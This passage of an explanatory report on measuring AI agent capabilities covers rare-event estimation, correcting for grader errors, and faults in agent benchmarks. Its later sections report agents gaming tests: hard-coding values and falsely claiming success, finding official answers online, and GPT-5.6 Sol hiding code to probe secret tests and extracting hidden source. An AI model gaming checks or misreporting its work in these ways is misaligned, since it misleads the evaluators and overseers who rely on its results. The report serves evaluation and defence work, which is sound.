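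The expert method's flaw is that it never assigns a step a probability above 1/2, even if the agent would get it right every time. In the repeated-doubling task, the agent submits a number, then repeatedly doubles it and submits the result, for eight milestones in total. The agent succeeded in 96% of complete attempts, but the expert method estimated 0.4%, or (1/2)⁸, because it counts each of the eight first choices as 1/2.

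No other conversion from bits to probabilities would fix this. If a designer adds trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task, each step adds at least one bit but hardly changes the chance of finishing. With enough of these steps, the easy task requires as many bits as a hard one, even though the two tasks have very different chances of being finished.

In the test by Højmark and colleagues, the expert saw 16 continuations per step and completed three runs per task. The estimates averaged 3%, while the true rate was 58%, and they had little relation to how hard the tasks were. The method gave the script task, which the agent almost always failed, a higher estimate than repeated doubling. The researchers left out runs in which the agent failed despite the expert's help, which should have made the estimates too high.

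The expert method can still help find out whether an agent can do something at all. It works on tasks without clear milestones, and the expert can steer the agent towards behavior that rarely appears on its own. But someone has to read several continuations at every step, which takes a lot of work, and the final number isn't a usable probability.

### Newer ways to estimate rare successes

Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing better methods from the study of rare events in physics and engineering. One is weighted ensemble sampling, first used in physical simulations. It runs many attempts side by side and pauses them at intervals to move effort towards the promising ones.

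Suppose evaluators start 100 attempts at the network attack, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first pause, 10 attempts have a shell, with a total weight of 0.1, and 90 don't, with a total weight of 0.9. The evaluators copy the first group until it has 50 attempts, each with a weight of 0.1/50 = 0.002. They cut the second group to 50 attempts at random, each with a weight of 0.9/50 = 0.018. If five attempts from the first group and one from the second go on to finish, the estimate is

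5 × 0.002 + 1 × 0.018 = 2.8%

Unlike the milestone method, this method counts an agent that finishes the task without passing the milestone. It also continues every attempt from a state that the agent reached by itself. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) show in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that the estimate is unbiased however the attempts are grouped, so a badly chosen milestone makes it less precise but doesn't bias it.

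Liu and colleagues tested the method on short text responses. For one story prompt, direct sampling put the chance of a toxic continuation at about 1 in 81,000. With far fewer samples, one version of the method gave an average estimate within 5% of that figure. This agreement is partly luck, because the direct figure is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million. The method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and when the groups were random, its estimate was zero in 91% of runs.

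Importance sampling, like expert best-of-N, makes a rare event happen more often, but it also corrects the estimate for the increase. Evaluators sample from an altered model, then multiply each result by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if the altered model writes a particular sentence 200 times as often, each occurrence counts for 1/200. Expert best-of-N has no such correction because nobody knows how likely the expert is to choose each continuation.

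In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) create the altered model by adjusting the original's weights, which requires access to them. They tested two small models on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. In one family of tests, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. The estimates were still rough, and for the smaller model, about one in twenty was wrong by a factor of 16 or more. Estimates can also be badly wrong if the altered model rarely takes a route that matters in the original, much as the milestone method misses routes that skip a milestone.

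*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also multiplies rates, but uses levels of severity instead of milestones. A response that scores above 9 for severity also scores above 8, so no response can skip a level. Most agent tasks have no such scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses intermediate levels, and its method produced fewer false estimates of zero than the alternatives.

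All of these tests involved text written by a model, not agents working through long tasks. Weighted ensemble sampling looks easiest to adapt, but evaluators would have to copy the whole environment at every pause, which rules out tasks on live websites.

### What developers report now

For the cyber tests in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google ran 10 to 200 complete attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but none of 13 newer ones that simulate whole attacks. The report's main text gives no product of milestone rates and no measure of expert help, although Google researchers proposed both estimators in 2024.

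Counting complete attempts includes successes by any route. On two of the 11 solved challenges, the model found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google counted both, after its experts read the transcripts and concluded that the model could probably have solved them the intended way. But the number of solved challenges depends on how many attempts the model gets. If its true success rate on a challenge were 1% per attempt, it would have about a 10% chance of solving it within 10 attempts and an 87% chance within 200.

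Researchers also run complete attempts at AISI's 32-step network attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* uses five attempts per model, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. It isn't clear whether any developer or institute still publishes estimates from either of the 2024 methods.

The rates for individual milestones are useful even without multiplying them. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, compares an agent's overall completion rate with its success rate once it has reached the relevant checkpoint. In most of its failed attempts at one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash never reached the information it needed to reuse later, although the failures had made it seem bad at reusing information it had already found.

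## How grading errors change capability estimates

Estimates of an agent's ability start from pass rates, which include the grader's errors. Even a grader that makes few errors can more than triple the measured pass rate on a hard milestone and understate the rate on an easy one.

### From the true pass rate to the observed one

Let p be the true pass rate, the share of attempts that really reached a milestone. The grader accepts a share s of these attempts and gives the rest false fails. Of the attempts that missed the milestone, it rejects a share c and gives the rest false passes. The observed pass rate, q, is therefore

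q = s p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

The first term counts the real passes that the grader accepted, and the second counts the false passes. With s = 0.90 and c = 0.95, 1,000 attempts give these results:

| True pass rate | Real passes accepted | False passes | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 6.7% |
| 33.3% | 300 of 333 | 33 of 667 | 33.3% |
| 80% | 720 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 73% |

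At a true success rate of 2%, failures outnumber successes by 49 to 1, so almost three-quarters of the observed passes are false. Progress is also hard to see, because doubling the true rate from 1% to 2% raises the observed rate only from 5.9% to 6.7%.

False passes and false failures cancel out when the true pass rate is (1 − c)/(2 − s − c), where s is the share of met milestones the grader passes and c is the share of unmet ones it fails. The observed rate is too high below that point and too low above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, so its scores are too high until the true rate reaches 75%. The model grader in Odysseys passed about 19% of unmet criteria and failed 4% of met ones. At those error rates, an agent that met 2% of the criteria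 would score about 21%.

### Correcting the rate with a human-graded sample

Solving the equation for p gives

p = (q + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

For the observed 6.7%, the formula gives 0.017/0.85 = 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

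To find s and c, people grade a sample of attempts that the grader has also graded. If people judge that 100 attempts reached the milestone and the grader accepted 90 of them, s is 0.90. If people judge that another 100 missed it and the grader rejected 95, c is 0.95.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They used a tenth of the votes to estimate s and c, then used GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts to estimate six models' win rates on the remaining votes. The correction reduced the error for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. The intervals were wide, though, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

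Much of that uncertainty comes from the human-graded sample. If the grader judges n attempts, and the sample has m₁ real passes and m₀ real failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

With 1,000 attempts and a sample of 100 passes and 100 failures, the corrected rate of 2% has a 95% interval from 0 to about 7%, which still includes the uncorrected 6.7%. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about c. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing up the sample. Following it here would mean sampling about ten failures for every pass, but that would only lower the top of the interval to about 6%.

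If people instead graded a random 200 of the 1,000 attempts and ignored the automatic grader, the standard error would be 1 point, compared with 2.7 for the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues show that, with unlimited automatic grading and s equal to c, the correction can beat human grading alone only if both values are above about 85%. Even when both are 95%, it helps only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven model graders they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

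When successes are rare, it takes less work to have people recheck every attempt that the grader passed. In the example, they would recheck 67 attempts, find 18 real successes, and report a success rate of 1.8%, missing only the two successes that the grader wrongly failed. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked accepted freelance projects in this way.

The correction also stops working if s + c is close to 1. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) explicitly assumes that the grader does better than random guessing, meaning that it passes real successes more often than failures. If it passes 50% of successes and 45% of failures, the denominator is 0.05, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate.

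The formula can give impossible results. If the observed rate in the example were 3%, the corrected rate would be −2.4%. Evaluators normally report this as 0, but it may mean that the sample doesn't represent the benchmark attempts. The share of successes can differ between the two, as long as the grader misgrades successes and failures at the same rates in both. But if most of the failures in the sample are attempts that did nothing, the estimate of c will be close to 1, even if the grader often passes near misses.

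The human verdicts also have to be right. People who read only the logs of SkillsBench attempts could barely tell successes from failures, so a correction based on their verdicts would also be unreliable.

### When the grader makes different mistakes for different agents

If s and c are the same for two agents, the observed gap between them is s + c − 1 times the true gap. The observed gap is therefore too small, but the better agent still ranks first. The ranking can be wrong if one agent is easier to misjudge, perhaps because it writes more confident reports.

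Suppose Agent A's true success rate is 30% and Agent B's is 25%. The grader accepts 90% of both agents' successes, but it rejects 95% of A's failures and only 85% of B's. A's observed rate is then 30.5% and B's is 33.8%, so B wrongly ranks first. Correcting both observed rates with A's error rates gives 30% for A and 33.8% for B, which slightly widens B's false lead. Correcting B's observed rate with B's own error rates gives the true 25%.

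Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case. Two models graded answers to exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, so he could compare every estimate with the truth. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The next table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the grader:

| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
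|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model first. Applying the same correction to both models made the error much larger, though the result still looked precise. The grader judged both models' answers poorly, but it was worse on Gemma's, where s + c − 1 was only 0.09, than on Qwen's, where it was 0.38. Correcting each model separately removed the false precision but left an interval too wide to be useful.

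PPI++ starts from the average human verdict on a sample of each model's own answers. It adds λ × (q − q_sample), where q and q_sample are the grader's pass rates on the full set and on the sample. The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the grader is poor, so the estimate moves towards the human average. PPI++ ranked the models correctly, but its estimate of the lead was about three times too large.

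A test for differing error rates doesn't catch every problem. In mathematics, Gemma's true lead over the other model was 0.3 points, and the grader's error rates for the two models did not clearly differ. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

These were small models answering exam questions, so the effect may differ in size for agents. But agent benchmarks run the same risk when they measure a grader's accuracy on a few models' logs and then use that grader to rank other models, as DeepRed does.

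### Small errors add up when every milestone must pass

If a task counts as complete only when every milestone passes, the completion result is much less reliable than any single milestone verdict. Suppose a task has 27 milestones, about the average on *OSWorld 2.0*, and the checks err independently. If each check wrongly fails 1% of correct work, a perfect attempt passes with probability 0.99²⁷, or 76%. If each wrongly fails 5%, the probability is 25%. The average partial scores for the same perfect attempts fall only to 0.99 and 0.95. For perfect attempts to pass 95% of the time, each check must wrongly fail less than 0.2% of correct work.

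Requiring an attempt to pass all 27 milestone checks also protects well against false passes, except on near misses. If each check passes 5% of wrong work and fails 1% of correct work, an attempt that misses one milestone passes about 4% of the time, and an attempt that misses three passes about once in 10,000 times.

Real errors aren't independent. If a single bug affects every check in the same 1% of attempts, 99% of perfect attempts still pass. The Odysseys results suggest that model graders' errors also cluster. With six criteria and a 4% chance of wrongly failing each, independent errors would fail about 22% of successful attempts, but the grader failed only 3%. To correct a completion rate, evaluators should therefore measure s and c directly for whole tasks.

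Grading errors also compound when evaluators multiply milestone pass rates. Suppose three milestones each have a true pass rate of 10%, so the chance of finishing the task is 1 in 1,000. If the grader passes 90% of successes (s = 0.90) and rejects 95% of failures (c = 0.95), the measured rate for each milestone is 13.5%, and the product is about 1 in 400. These errors make the estimate too high, although successes by unexpected routes push it down.

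### Distortions in ten widely used benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for faults like these in existing benchmarks and distinguished two requirements. Outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task only if it has the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure, so a task with a shortcut fails this requirement even if the grader makes no errors.

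The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is based on these requirements and adds a third part on how developers report results. Its items include whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer, whether the agent can reach the correct answers, whether the check also tests for unwanted changes, and whether an automatic solver can complete the task. Of the ten popular open-source benchmarks assessed with it, seven had problems with outcome validity, seven with task validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

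They then ran experiments to estimate the effect of some of the faults:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | An agent passes impossible requests by doing nothing | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance software work | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
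| WebArena, web tasks | Text matching ignores extra answers, and a model grader accepts an empty reply | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the designers wrote the checks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The do-nothing agent beat an agent running GPT-4o, which scored 35%. An agent that tries to help will often break a rule on an impossible request, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-4o's score was 38 points too high. The SWE-Lancer figure is likewise the most that an agent could gain, and the study doesn't show that any tested agent cheated this way. The KernelBench figure, by contrast, comes from code that agents produced. On OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%) were broken. An agent would lose 28 points only if it had solved all 13, so that figure may be closer to an upper limit.

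All of these are faults in grading whole tasks, but the same checks often grade milestones.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

False fails matter most when agents are good, because they limit the score an agent can reach without cheating. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

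The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, those that the model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems:

- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, because they required details of one particular solution. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions.
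- 18.8% had tests that were too wide, because they checked for work the description didn't request. One description covers a single bug, but its tests cover three.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with. But the 82 faulty problems are still 16% of all 500. If no agent could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a score of 80.9% would be close to that maximum.

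Agents passed some problems that looked almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. An overly narrow test therefore rejects good solutions and also favors models that have seen the original one.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, looking for more signs that they had seen the problems in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some of the problems. Because models differ in which problems they have seen, this exposure can change rankings as well as scores.

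The audit couldn't find false passes, because it covered only problems that a model often failed. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found false passes on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and say that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

### Passing the check without doing the work

The value of c depends on the agent as well as the grader when the agent looks for ways to pass the check without doing the task. In the expense claim example, an agent could change the status field to "submitted" without filling in the form.

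Suppose an agent completes 20% of a set of tasks. With s = 0.90 and c = 0.95, its score is 22%. A new version is no better at the tasks, but it edits the status field in half of the attempts it can't finish, which raises its score to 60%. The old value of c came from a human-graded sample that contained no cheating, so using it to correct the score raises the estimate further, to 65%.

Milestones provide some protection against forged results, because an agent that forges the final file may still fail the checks on earlier steps. But in benchmarks that give full credit for a correct final product, as *TheAgentCompany* does, an agent that successfully forges that product gets credit for every milestone.

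Reading the logs can reveal such behavior. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 attempts on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. They examined 1,634 attempts on three of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search logs for specified behavior.

In eight cases on AssistantBench, which asks questions that require web searches, agents found the official answer in the benchmark's dataset on the website Hugging Face or in a research paper. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, and CORE-Bench, which tests the reproduction of published research, some agents wrote plausible values directly into their code to pass the tests. One agent added "reasonable" constants to a script and then claimed success.

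With only eight cases, these shortcuts probably changed the average scores very little. A fault in the program around the model was more serious. The official agent for TAU-bench (also called τ-bench) included worked examples taken from the test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and discarded all the results.

The logs also showed that in roughly 40% of failed attempts, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Some of these attempts would have failed anyway, but counting them all as the agent's failures probably understates its ability.

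### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. In June 2026, a decision about cheating changed this estimate by a factor of more than 20. The estimate concerns whole tasks, but the same decision would arise in scoring milestones.

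METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard agent program. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

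| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. If cheating counts as success, it is far ahead of both.

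Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task within the rules, but it probably understates what the model could do if it couldn't cheat. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out assumes that the model would have done as well on the discarded attempts as on the others of similar length. It also removes all the data for several long tasks. Such data was already scarce, since only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

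METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judged that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art. It also notes that the wording of the task and the agent's instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most direct evidence comes from repairs to individual checks. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents exploit real security flaws in web applications. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The check searched the database log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. In another attack, the agent has to make the website contact a forbidden server. Agents passed suspiciously often in trial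 runs because they could contact the server themselves. Blocking this shortcut lowered success rates by 10 points.

Those repairs clearly worked, but they were made to a single benchmark, which some of the same researchers had built. Nobody seems to have compared benchmarks designed with and without the checklist.

Human review also finds real errors, as it did when Gan and colleagues regraded WebArena-Lite, but a single review before release isn't enough. Three experts had reviewed each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI still found the faults described above. Switching benchmarks didn't solve the problem either. The February audit recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

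The statistical correction works in tests where its assumptions hold. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with known error rates 10,000 times for each true pass rate. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never did. The evidence favors using a separate human-graded sample for each agent when comparing agents, although even the best method in Fiedler's biology test got the size of the gap between them wrong.

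Log inspection can find shortcuts, but its accuracy at this is uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of 31 to 49 logs flagged for ignoring instructions or double-checking work, not for cheating, and found that 87% to 100% of the flags were right. They didn't measure how many cases the tool missed, so a lack of flags isn't good evidence that an agent took no shortcuts.

Other remedies are still mostly proposals. OpenAI recommends having experts write tasks privately and password-protecting published solutions. Fiedler wants evaluators to publish s and c, with intervals, for every model they compare. Kapoor and colleagues argue that every agent leaderboard should include systematic log analysis. To deal with cheating, evaluators could close each exploit they find and rerun the affected tasks. They would then have new data and would not need to choose between METR's three rules. This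 would work only for the exploits they had noticed, and a capable agent might find others.
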